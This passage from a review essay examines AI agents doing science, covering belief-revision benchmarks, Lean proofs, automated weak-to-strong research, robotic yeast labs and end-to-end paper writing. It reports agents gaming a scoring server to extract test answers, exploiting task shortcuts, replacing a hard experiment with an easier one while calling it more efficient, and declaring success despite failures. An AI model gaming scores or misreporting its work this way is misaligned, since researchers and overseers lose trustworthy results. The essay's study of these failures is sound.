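The 26% figure has a similar problem. It includes traces in which nothing refuted the hypothesis, so the agent had no reason to revise it, and the figure therefore doesn't show that agents ignored three refutations out of four. Unresolved contradictions are a better measure of how often agents disregard contrary evidence, and Claude left one in 23% of its traces. That is still poor, but much less damning than the headline figure suggests. The figures for individual models are also uncertain, because the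 paper's appendix gives Claude's rate of revision after refutation as 41% in a table and 4% in the text.

Claude labelled the traces and was also one of the models tested. Three experts reviewed 25 of the labelled traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, which suggests that most of the links Claude drew were correct. The review is weaker evidence that Claude found all the links, because it was told to leave out any it was unsure of. Written traces may also leave out much of a model's reasoning, and if an agent used a result without saying so, the graph would show that result as unused.

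Even with these problems, the examples show that agents sometimes get the evidence they need and then disregard it. The researchers attribute this mainly to the models rather than the scaffolds. To separate the two, they first gave each model a quiz on the knowledge and reasoning that each area requires. They assumed that the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then used the estimated abilities to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the predictions explained, the area and the breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

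That last number depends on how much the models and scaffolds in the study varied. The three models differed greatly in ability, but the two scaffolds were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a more elaborate scaffold, such as one with a separate critic, would make no difference.

Another experiment is better evidence that the problem lies in the models. The researchers started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. On the task of building a machine-learning predictor, replaying one or two steps was enough to raise the success rate. On the spectra, ion and synthesis tasks, the agents improved only if they started one or two steps from the end. Replaying the late steps of a failed run reduced success on the spectra and ion tasks to 12% or less, so the agents seldom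 recovered from mistakes in the replayed steps.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself must become a training target, and suggest that their tasks could provide process rewards. But rewarding the patterns in the table directly would be a mistake, because an agent that earned points for revising its beliefs could learn to start with a bad hypothesis so that it could revise it later.

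### Wason's task for language models

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a game about categories, because models have probably read about the original 2, 4, 6 version. The model playing the game might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, which are all vertebrates, when the rule is "animal". On each turn, it either proposes three more items and states the hypothesis it is testing, or guesses the rule. A second copy of the model tells it whether the items fit or the guess is correct. The player wins if it names the rule within 20 turns.

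The examples always come from a narrower category than the rule, so the player usually starts with a hypothesis that is too narrow. As in Wason's task, only a negative test can refute it, so a player that suspects "vertebrate" should try three insects.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. Models without extended reasoning won at most 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with extended reasoning. GPT-5-Nano, for example, won only 12%.

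The models that won more also ran more negative tests. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78. The second copy sometimes gave a wrong answer, but this had little effect on which models won.

To account for Klayman and Ha's argument, Bertolazzi and colleagues had a model classify how each hypothesis related to the true rule. For almost every player, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns, so a negative test was usually the right choice. But this depends on the game, and a model that learned from it to prefer negative tests everywhere would do badly when its hypotheses were too broad.

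Some losses had little to do with testing, because even a player that tests carefully still has to think of the right hypothesis. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least once a rule about the words themselves, such as that they all start with the same letter, probably because it had run out of better ideas.

### Planning experiments on simulated reactions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) sets a task closer to laboratory work. The agent must identify how a catalyst turns one chemical into another, given a list of 20 possible mechanisms. In one, for example, the catalyst has to become active first, and in another it gradually stops working. To distinguish between them, the agent can run five simulated experiments, choosing the initial amounts of starting material, product and catalyst for each.

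After each experiment, software fits all 20 mechanisms to the data so far and gives the agent a score for each. The score is a negative log-likelihood L, and lower is better. Kuroki and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities and measure the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

p_i = e^(−L_i) / Σ_j e^(−L_j)

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

A mechanism whose score is 1 lower than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. The entropy is about 3.0 if all 20 mechanisms are equally probable, 0.69 if only two remain and are equally probable, and 0 if one is certain.

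An agent succeeds if the true mechanism has the best score after the fifth experiment. The agent doesn't have to name the mechanism, so the benchmark measures whether it chose informative experiments, not whether it reached the right conclusion.

Kuroki and colleagues compared ten agents with two standard methods on 200 reactions. One, Latin hypercube sampling, spreads the five experiments evenly over the possible conditions without using their results. The other, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to choose conditions that should reduce the entropy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat both methods. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 roughly matched Latin hypercube sampling, the stronger of the two methods.

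The version of Bayesian optimization that agents beat was a fairly weak baseline. Its only information about the mechanisms was the entropy after each experiment, and it chose its first two experiments without any results, so it had only three chances to adapt. Another program, which simulated the results expected under each mechanism before choosing an experiment, did better than every agent.

The researchers also wanted to know where the weaker agents went wrong. Two judging models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 120 traces from each agent on four steps, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each (neither judge's scores for its own traces counted):

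- belief update: whether the agent kept the mechanisms that the fit scores supported
- hypothesis discrimination: whether it identified how those mechanisms differ
- experiment design: whether its next experiment probed the difference
- prediction: whether it said what each mechanism would lead it to observe

All ten agents scored near the maximum on belief update, and most did well on discrimination. They differed much more on design and prediction, and the strongest agents did well on all four steps. In one pair of traces, both agents narrowed the possibilities to the same few mechanisms. The better agent proposed an experiment with very little starting material, because the reaction would then stall under one mechanism but continue under two others. The weaker agent added some product to see whether the reaction would "reset", which had little to do with the difference it was trying to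 test.

Across the ten agents, success had a rank correlation of 0.92 with experiment design scores and 0.74 with prediction scores. But the judges scored how well an agent argued for an experiment, without seeing how informative the experiment turned out to be. Two chemistry researchers independently scored 60 of the traces. Both largely agreed with the judges about which agents predicted well, but only one clearly agreed about which designed good experiments.

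When nine of the agents received explicit instructions to carry out the four steps, all nine got higher average scores for prediction. They sounded more scientific, but their experiments were not clearly more informative. Their success rates changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Newer models or easier tasks?

Newer models can't be the whole reason these results look so much better than those of Ríos-García and colleagues, because GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B did poorly in that earlier study and well on other tasks. In the earlier study, GPT-4o revised its beliefs after a refutation in 21% of traces and GPT-OSS-120B in 13%. Yet GPT-4o did nearly as well as possible on belief update in the reaction benchmark, and GPT-OSS-120B came second of 12 in the category game.

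The newer tasks also do much of the agent's work for it. In the reaction benchmark, the agent starts with a complete list of hypotheses, and software calculates how well the evidence supports each one, so updating its beliefs mostly means reading 20 numbers. The category game makes the player state a hypothesis before each test and answers yes or no. Real research is more like identifying an unknown molecule, where the agent has to think of the candidates itself, decide which of several spectra matters, and work out whether a mismatch comes from an error or rules out the candidate.

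Using a better model does help. The strongest agents in the reaction benchmark designed much better experiments than GPT-4o, and the best model in the category game easily beat those without extended reasoning. But none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Running those models on the spectra and ion tasks would most directly show how much better agents have become at testing and revising their ideas.

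It is also unclear how agents compare with people, because the three studies compared models with one another or with standard algorithms, and used human experts only to check labels and scores. Comparing the category game with Wason's experiment gives a rough idea. The game allows wrong guesses, so the fairer comparison is with all the students who eventually found the rule, not just the 21% who were right on their first announcement. At least 16 of the 29 students, or 55%, had found it by their second. GPT-5.2-Chat's 75% is higher, but the rules were different, and psychology students in 1960 were not trained scientists.

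Experts and models did work on the same problems in TasteVal, but that test compared their results rather than their conduct.

### Making agents record their beliefs

If agents lose track of their evidence, software can make them write down what they believe. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) designed a protocol that gives each hypothesis its own permanent record, including the probability the agent currently assigns to it. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. It has to shelve any hypothesis it can't test further and give a reason.

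In one run, a hypothesis started at 0.35 and fell to 0.16 after a test. Bayes' rule gives a way to judge whether a change like this is reasonable:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

The odds fell from about 0.54 to 0.19, which is the right change if the result was about 2.8 times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true. Someone who disagrees with the agent can therefore dispute that number instead of searching a long trace for where the agent revised its estimate.

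Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on open questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours, and why. On one question, they compared a GPT-5.5 agent that used the protocol with a GPT-5.5 agent that only made and revised plans, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. With the protocol, 78% of the transitions from evidence led directly to a belief update. The difference is partly by design, since only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs, and the planning agent may have revised its beliefs without recording the change.

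The records are more informative about how the agent treats the hypotheses it favours. It abandoned some plausible ones. Its confidence in a hypothesis about the electrons in a family of minerals fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in a refined version then fell from 0.58 to 0.18. But across all three research questions, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right to be confident, or may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough.

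Some evidence suggests the second explanation. When the agent merged several hypotheses into one, it gave the new hypothesis an average starting probability of 0.81, which already meets the threshold for support. If a merged hypothesis claims everything the original hypotheses did, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If four independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is only 0.66. Testing the protocol on questions with known answers, including some where the attractive hypothesis is false, would show whether the agent's confidence is justified.

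## How much does success depend on fast, digital feedback?

Fast feedback helps an AI system both in training and during a research project. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored attempts, which is impractical if each score takes a month. An agent that gets results within minutes can correct dozens of mistakes before a slower experiment produces its first measurement. The case for AI assumes that a model can practise research on digital tasks, where results come quickly. If feedback matters as much as Wei's verifier's law implies, AI should do best in mathematics, fairly well in AI research, and worst in laboratory science.

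### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker accepts a step only if it follows logically from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) gives an idea of how much a model can do with such a checker. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete version in Lean in 11 days. It proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, or nearly two a minute, and Lean could check each one before the whole proof was finished.

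Wiles had already proved Fermat's theorem, but nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers confirmed that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. One of those checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

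Alpöge supplied much of the direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), citing Quanta Magazine, describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

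Lean can quickly reject a faulty step, but it can't show whether a valid step leads anywhere useful, so somebody still has to judge which approaches deserve more effort. The amount of guidance varies a lot, though. According to Torres, most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt.

In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, so the axis is a smaller space that the rotation maps onto itself. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind must preserve some smaller space in this way, even in infinitely many dimensions. The model constructed one that preserves none, proving that the answer is no. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) credits Anthropic's researchers with reading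 and confirming the proof and improving its presentation. Three independent checkers accepted the Lean version of the proof.

A proof checked in Lean can still leave mathematicians without an explanation. Alpöge released no paper on the Riemann hypothesis because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements it doesn't yet prove. Lean's feedback is therefore excellent for getting results but helps much less with progress, which depends on other people understanding a method well enough to use it.

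### AI research with a fixed score

AI research has no test as certain as a proof checker, but a computer can measure some of its results. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

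The models all started from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that they became much better at this type of task within a year. But the figures don't mean that the model is thirteen times as good as the researcher. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that real training runs wouldn't gain as much. It also gives no figure for what a person could reach in a month.

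The same method works on a product with real users. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes how an Anthropic team used Claude to speed up the company's website and desktop app. The team concentrated on four things that make up 95% of what users do. For one of them, the time until someone can start typing on a freshly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55 at the 75th percentile. Their explanation is that "once Claude can measure something, it can make it faster", so they kept looking for more things to measure.

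In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) reach a similar conclusion about research in general. They think scientists can use agents most efficiently when they can check the result against a criterion set in advance. Speed is an easy criterion because everybody agrees how to time a program. For most open research problems, someone first has to invent a measure, and the agents' work is only as useful as that measure.

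### An open problem with a measurable answer

If AI systems become smarter than people, people will have to supervise work that they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. The aim is for the strong model to do almost as well as it would have with correct labels.

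The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. S is the strong model's accuracy when the weak model is its only supervisor. As a made-up example, suppose W is 60% and C is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A method that brings S to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of those points, for a PGR of 0.23. One that brings S to 79.4% recovers 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97.

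*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026, compared people and AI agents at finding ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

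Each agent worked separately but shared its code and findings with the others. The agents proposed ideas, designed experiments and analysed the results without a prescribed procedure. Both models were small enough that a training run took less than two hours, so there was time for hundreds of runs. The agents never saw the correct answers to the test. They could send their predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR.

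The researchers describe most of the agents' methods as simple and intuitive, but call a few of them "alien". One of the alien methods favoured examples whose nearest neighbours in the strong model's internal representation had the same label from the weak model. If similar examples have the same label, the label is probably right. The agent combined this with a few other signals, kept the better half of the examples and trained the strong model only on those, which recovered 75% of the gap. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers say they had expected to fail.

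The comparison between people and agents was uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The study therefore doesn't establish that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a researcher's, but it does show that money can buy a lot of progress on a problem like this without a person directing each step.

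People chose the problem, prepared the data and decided how to measure success. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the strong model on its own predictions, and they improved more slowly. More detailed instructions seemed to make things worse. In preliminary runs, agents given a fixed sequence from proposal to full experiment did worse than agents given no sequence, because they were pushed into full training before they had tested the assumption behind an idea. Agents without the sequence tended to run a small test first, which is also a research pattern, but they chose it because it suited the idea.

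### When the score is too informative

Agents also exploited the server's precise scores. An agent could change its answer to a single test question, resubmit everything and see whether the PGR went up, which revealed the correct answer. Agents did this for the five answers they were least sure of. Some also trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

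Two other tasks were even easier to game. On the math task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they didn't need the weak model. On the programming task, they ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on tasks the agents had not developed them for, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be noise.

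This was one method on one large model, and the researchers suspect that they poorly extracted the large model's own preferences, which the method relies on. Some of the agents' discoveries may still work at scale, but the failure shows the risk of using a fast substitute for a slow test. People care about supervising the most capable models, but the agents got their feedback from models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights because experiments on those finish in under two hours. The agents may have found methods that exploit peculiarities of the small models.

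In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where an alignment failure is a case of a model behaving in a way its developers didn't intend. According to a Korean news report, 송 (2026), *앤트로픽 클로드, 인간 안전연구자 28명 제치고 시간당 4달러로 성과 냈다*, Claude made improvements on all ten of the study's problems, did better than 28 human safety researchers, and cost about $4 an hour. This is stronger evidence than success on a single problem, but reducing a known failure is much easier to score than noticing one that nobody has thought to look for.

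### Experiments on living yeast

Using a faster computer to plan a yeast experiment doesn't make the yeast grow faster. Ross King's group started automating yeast experiments long before language models could help. Its first robot scientist, Adam, proposed which genes were responsible for certain yeast enzymes and ran experiments to test its proposals. A second, Eve, searched for drugs. In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that the group had added language models and automated reasoning to Eve and created a closed-loop laboratory, in which the results of each experiment help determine the next. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes it as capable of research "with minimal human intervention".

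Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, give the details. People set the scope. They chose yeast, the databases, the equipment and the type of question, which was how a nutrient changes the cells' resistance to something harmful. The system then did most of the work:

1. Software searched about 60,000 facts about yeast for recurring patterns, and linked these to the levels of amino acids that earlier researchers had measured in thousands of strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses.
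2. For each amino acid it investigated, the system picked the hypothesis with the strongest statistical support. It also picked a control, usually a different amino acid, to show whether any effect was specific to the first one.
3. Language models designed the experiment and turned it into instructions for robots, which grew the cells and measured their growth and chemistry.
4. Software analysed the results and stored them in a database, including results that contradicted the hypothesis.

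People prepared some of the solutions, occasionally moved plates and files between machines, and checked that the proposed experiments were safe.

The researchers report on nine hypotheses. The system tested eight with new experiments and the last with data it already had.

| Nutrient added | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
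| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline (existing data) | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change |

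Three of the predictions were right, three were the opposite of what happened, and three had no clear result. The system did no better than a coin toss on the six clear results, but six is too few to judge its ability. Only the prediction about arginine and caffeine was right in every respect. In the other two successful cases, the nutrient did not build up inside the cells as predicted, so the resistance must have changed for some other reason.

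The experiments were still useful because they revealed several effects that were new to science. The laboratory also followed up on one failure, in which glutamate had the wrong effect on cells exposed to formic acid. Software looked for other substances whose levels in those cells were related to growth and ranked them. The system then tested the highest-ranked one available in the laboratory, aminoadipate, which partly protected the cells from the acid. The researchers warn that the combined effect is harder to interpret because aminoadipate and formic acid are each very toxic on their own, and a cell that has almost stopped growing can't slow down much more.

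The experiment on glutamate and formic acid had an even more surprising result, which was that alanine, the control, almost cancelled the harm from the acid. Simon's surprise heuristic would be to find out how far this effect extends and what causes it, but the follow-up experiment tested aminoadipate instead. The system's procedure was good for refining its initial hypothesis but didn't lead it to the largest effect in its data.

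Two problems have causes other than the slowness of yeast. King himself says that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the broader significance of results and overseeing the ethics. The language models did poorly on hypotheses that combined several conditions, sometimes confusing an increase with a decrease.

### Research in invented worlds

Giving the agents a simulated laboratory is one way to separate the effect of slow experiments from their other weaknesses. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five virtual worlds for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding agency. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so a model can't succeed by remembering textbooks. An agent called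 Albert has up to 24 hours to explore each world with three to six instruments and submit a theory.

Albert is a scaffold that divides the work among several roles. One proposes competing hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiment. Every language model works in the same scaffold, which makes the models easier to compare.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the causal world but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 rules across all five worlds. The scoring was generous, since it used each model's best run out of three and didn't penalise false rules.

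These models are no longer the strongest, and scores had risen sharply in the six months before the test. But the agents missed many of the rules even though they could run simulated experiments for a whole day. Fast feedback doesn't help much if an agent never thinks of the right hypothesis or never runs the experiment that would reveal its mistake.

In the agency's second test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds to make the best possible material. The first 15 experiments carried no penalty, and each further one reduced the final score. Every measurement contained random error, but the final score depended on the material's true quality.

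Noise matters more when an agent tries many options, because the best measurement is probably a lucky one. Suppose 100 materials all have a true quality of 50, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The highest reading will be about 62.5 on average. An agent that accepts this reading will wrongly conclude that it has found a better material. It can check by measuring that material again, but this requires another experiment.

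When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average. It often built elaborate optimisation programs and used about 159 experiments per run. GPT-5.4 found somewhat worse materials with about 35. In a simulation, the extra 124 experiments may be worth running to find a better material. If each experiment took three weeks and had to follow the previous one, a run would take Gemini about nine years and GPT-5.4 about two. An agent trained where experiments are quick and cheap could easily learn habits that are impractical in a real laboratory.

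### The arithmetic of slow experiments

The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) compares biomedicine with mathematics and the search for better computer programs. In those two fields, checking a candidate costs almost nothing, so a system can generate huge numbers of them and keep the best. This has led to progress on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. For example, a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient, and the dish test doesn't show why.

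Feedback speed limits how many attempts an agent can make in sequence. In a year, it can make 8,760 attempts if each takes one hour, but about 17 if each takes three weeks.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because each round of attempts has to be scored before the model can improve and start the next. Lin and colleagues described a typical training run as 100 rounds of 256 attempts each. Even if 256 laboratories could run each round's three-week experiments at the same time, the training run would take 300 weeks, or almost six years, and the model would be obsolete long before the end.

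This is a strong argument against training directly on slow experiments, but the optimists plan to rely on transfer from digital tasks instead. Faraday's training is the best evidence so far that research skills transfer to new subjects. But all of its tasks were computational, so Faraday never had to work with contaminated samples or decide whether to spend another three weeks on a result.

Even if the skills transfer perfectly, slow experiments limit how much faster the whole project can go. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the size of this limit. If a share p of a project becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

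1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A 100-week project might involve 80 weeks of reading, programming, analysis and writing, and 20 weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI made the first part a hundred times faster, that part would take 0.8 weeks and the whole project 20.8 weeks, so the project would be only 4.8 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the project would be only five times as fast.

Human review can also be a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that it became the new constraint as AI wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic also points out that even a more intelligent AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

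A fivefold speed-up would still be enormous, since a field could complete fifty years' worth of projects in ten. Amdahl's law limits how far AI can outpace people in laboratory science, but it doesn't give people an advantage, because they also have to wait for the yeast to grow.

### Ways around the wait

One way to deal with slow experiments is to run more of them at once. *Genesis* (2024) describes a successor to Adam and Eve that King's group has been building to run a thousand small yeast cultures in parallel. Suppose a biologist knows that one of 1,024 genes causes an effect. Testing half of the remaining genes at a time would identify it in ten rounds, or 30 weeks if each round took three. Testing every gene separately but at the same time would take only three weeks. This would require about a hundred times as many tests, so it makes sense only if automation makes each test cheap.

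Parallel experiments help less when the result of one determines what the next should be. Nobody would have tested aminoadipate in the yeast laboratory if the experiment with glutamate hadn't pointed to it. A laboratory could test every possible follow-up in advance, but the number of possibilities multiplies at each step. With 50 plausible options per step, it would have to test 125,000 combinations to cover three steps.

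Another reply is to replace some experiments with simulations. This works well when scientists understand a system well enough to predict its behaviour, as they do for many engineering problems. It is harder for the questions where discoveries are most needed, because a simulator can't reliably reward a correct answer that depends on facts missing from it. The yeast hypotheses came from a large body of existing data, and half of the predictions with a clear result were wrong. A simulator built from the same data would probably have made similar mistakes, and a model trained on it would have learned to repeat them. In a related problem, Lin and colleagues' predictor became worse than random until they updated it with real results. Simulations can reduce the number of real experiments, but some are still needed to keep the simulator accurate.

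The most promising response is to choose experiments better, so that fewer are needed. Suppose that in the 100-week project, AI still makes the digital work a hundred times faster but also halves the number of experiments. The waiting falls from 20 weeks to 10, and the whole project takes 10.8 weeks instead of 20.8. That makes it 9.3 times as fast as the original, compared with a limit of five times when AI speeds up only the digital work.

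Good records can provide feedback without a new experiment. Before testing whether proline weakens yeast's resistance to formic acid, the Chalmers system searched its database and found that it had already used proline as a control in an experiment with that acid. The data showed no such effect, so the system could give the hypothesis a lower priority without growing any cells. Zitnik proposes a similar arrangement for biomedicine, in which AI keeps rechecking hypotheses as results accumulate and scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

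Leaving that choice to AI would require evidence that it chooses well when each mistake wastes weeks. In TasteVal, the best model matched the human experts' results with less than half as much computing, which is encouraging. But all the problems in TasteVal came from AI research, where an agent can run a few bad experiments and still find a good one.

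## Can AI agents carry a project from a research question to a finished paper?

End-to-end research means that one system does a whole project, from choosing the question to producing a result that others can check. An agent that designs good experiments can still fail at this, because it also has to decide which results to trust and when to start again. Most attempts so far have been in AI research, where agents can run every experiment on a computer. These attempts differ in how much people helped and in who judged the finished papers, and whether an attempt counts as a success depends heavily on both.

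### Passing review at a workshop

The best-known attempt is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It uses a language model to propose hypotheses, code and run experiments, analyse the results and draft a manuscript. The first version, from 2024, started from code that people had written for each topic. The second wrote its own code and explored experiments as a tree, continuing the branches that looked promising.

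In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the second version's manuscripts for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a major AI conference. People had given the system the workshop's theme and picked the three manuscripts. One scored above the acceptance threshold, which was a milestone for an AI system, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. But the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical submissions.

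The first version of the system also found shortcuts. Some of its ideas for training a small language model improved the model's score by letting it see the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues later had to block the same flaw.

Nature published *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the full account of the system, in March 2026. The system includes an automated reviewer, which reads a paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. On papers from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, the reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would score 50%. Human reviewers do about as well at predicting one another's decisions.

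This reviewer gives The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system runs on newer models, and with recent ones the average paper scores close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. The reviewer is 66% accurate, which is enough to show a trend across many papers but not to judge a single paper reliably.

### One paper from four projects

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes all four of its projects, including the failures that a report on only an accepted paper would leave out. The scaffold was simple. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as hypotheses, planning and evaluation, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. AI models generated and ranked ideas from more than 135 published papers. The researchers then asked the source papers' authors about the best ideas and took four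 forward.

Three of the four projects failed while the agents were running experiments or evaluating results. The fourth tested a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The method didn't work well, and the paper explained why. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. Three AI reviewers gave it 4, 4 and 6 out of 6, and a human reviewer gave it 4.

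Trehan and Chopra rated the experimental design, execution and writing as at least 95% AI work. That seems generous, because people decided to stop most of the failing experiments and edited the paper with Claude in two rounds, one of them to tone down its claims. Such decisions take little time but a lot of judgement, so a percentage of the work understates the human contribution.

Six problems kept recurring:

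- The agents fell back on software and data formats that were common in their training data, even when told to look up the current ones.
- When an experiment was difficult or slow, they replaced it with an easier one.
- They forgot earlier decisions, and sometimes set new values for an experiment instead of checking the plan.
- They announced success despite obvious failures, such as a baseline that scored less than a tenth of its published result.
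- They knew too little about the field.
- They had weak taste in designing experiments.

The second problem does the most harm to the scientific method because the experiment no longer tests the hypothesis. One project was meant to combine a world model, which predicts what will happen next in an environment, with a planner that searches ahead. Training was slow and hit time limits after only 1% of its steps. The coding agent then rewrote the program to use a simpler method, which it described as more efficient. The new program could not show whether the original idea worked.

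### Questions from unpublished papers

The models in those projects are now more than a year old. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests a stronger model with a method called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

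This is open-ended research, in which neither the right approach nor the measure of success is fixed in advance. When Anthropic's agents beat two researchers at training a strong model on a weak model's labels, a server scored each of the agents' attempts. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress.

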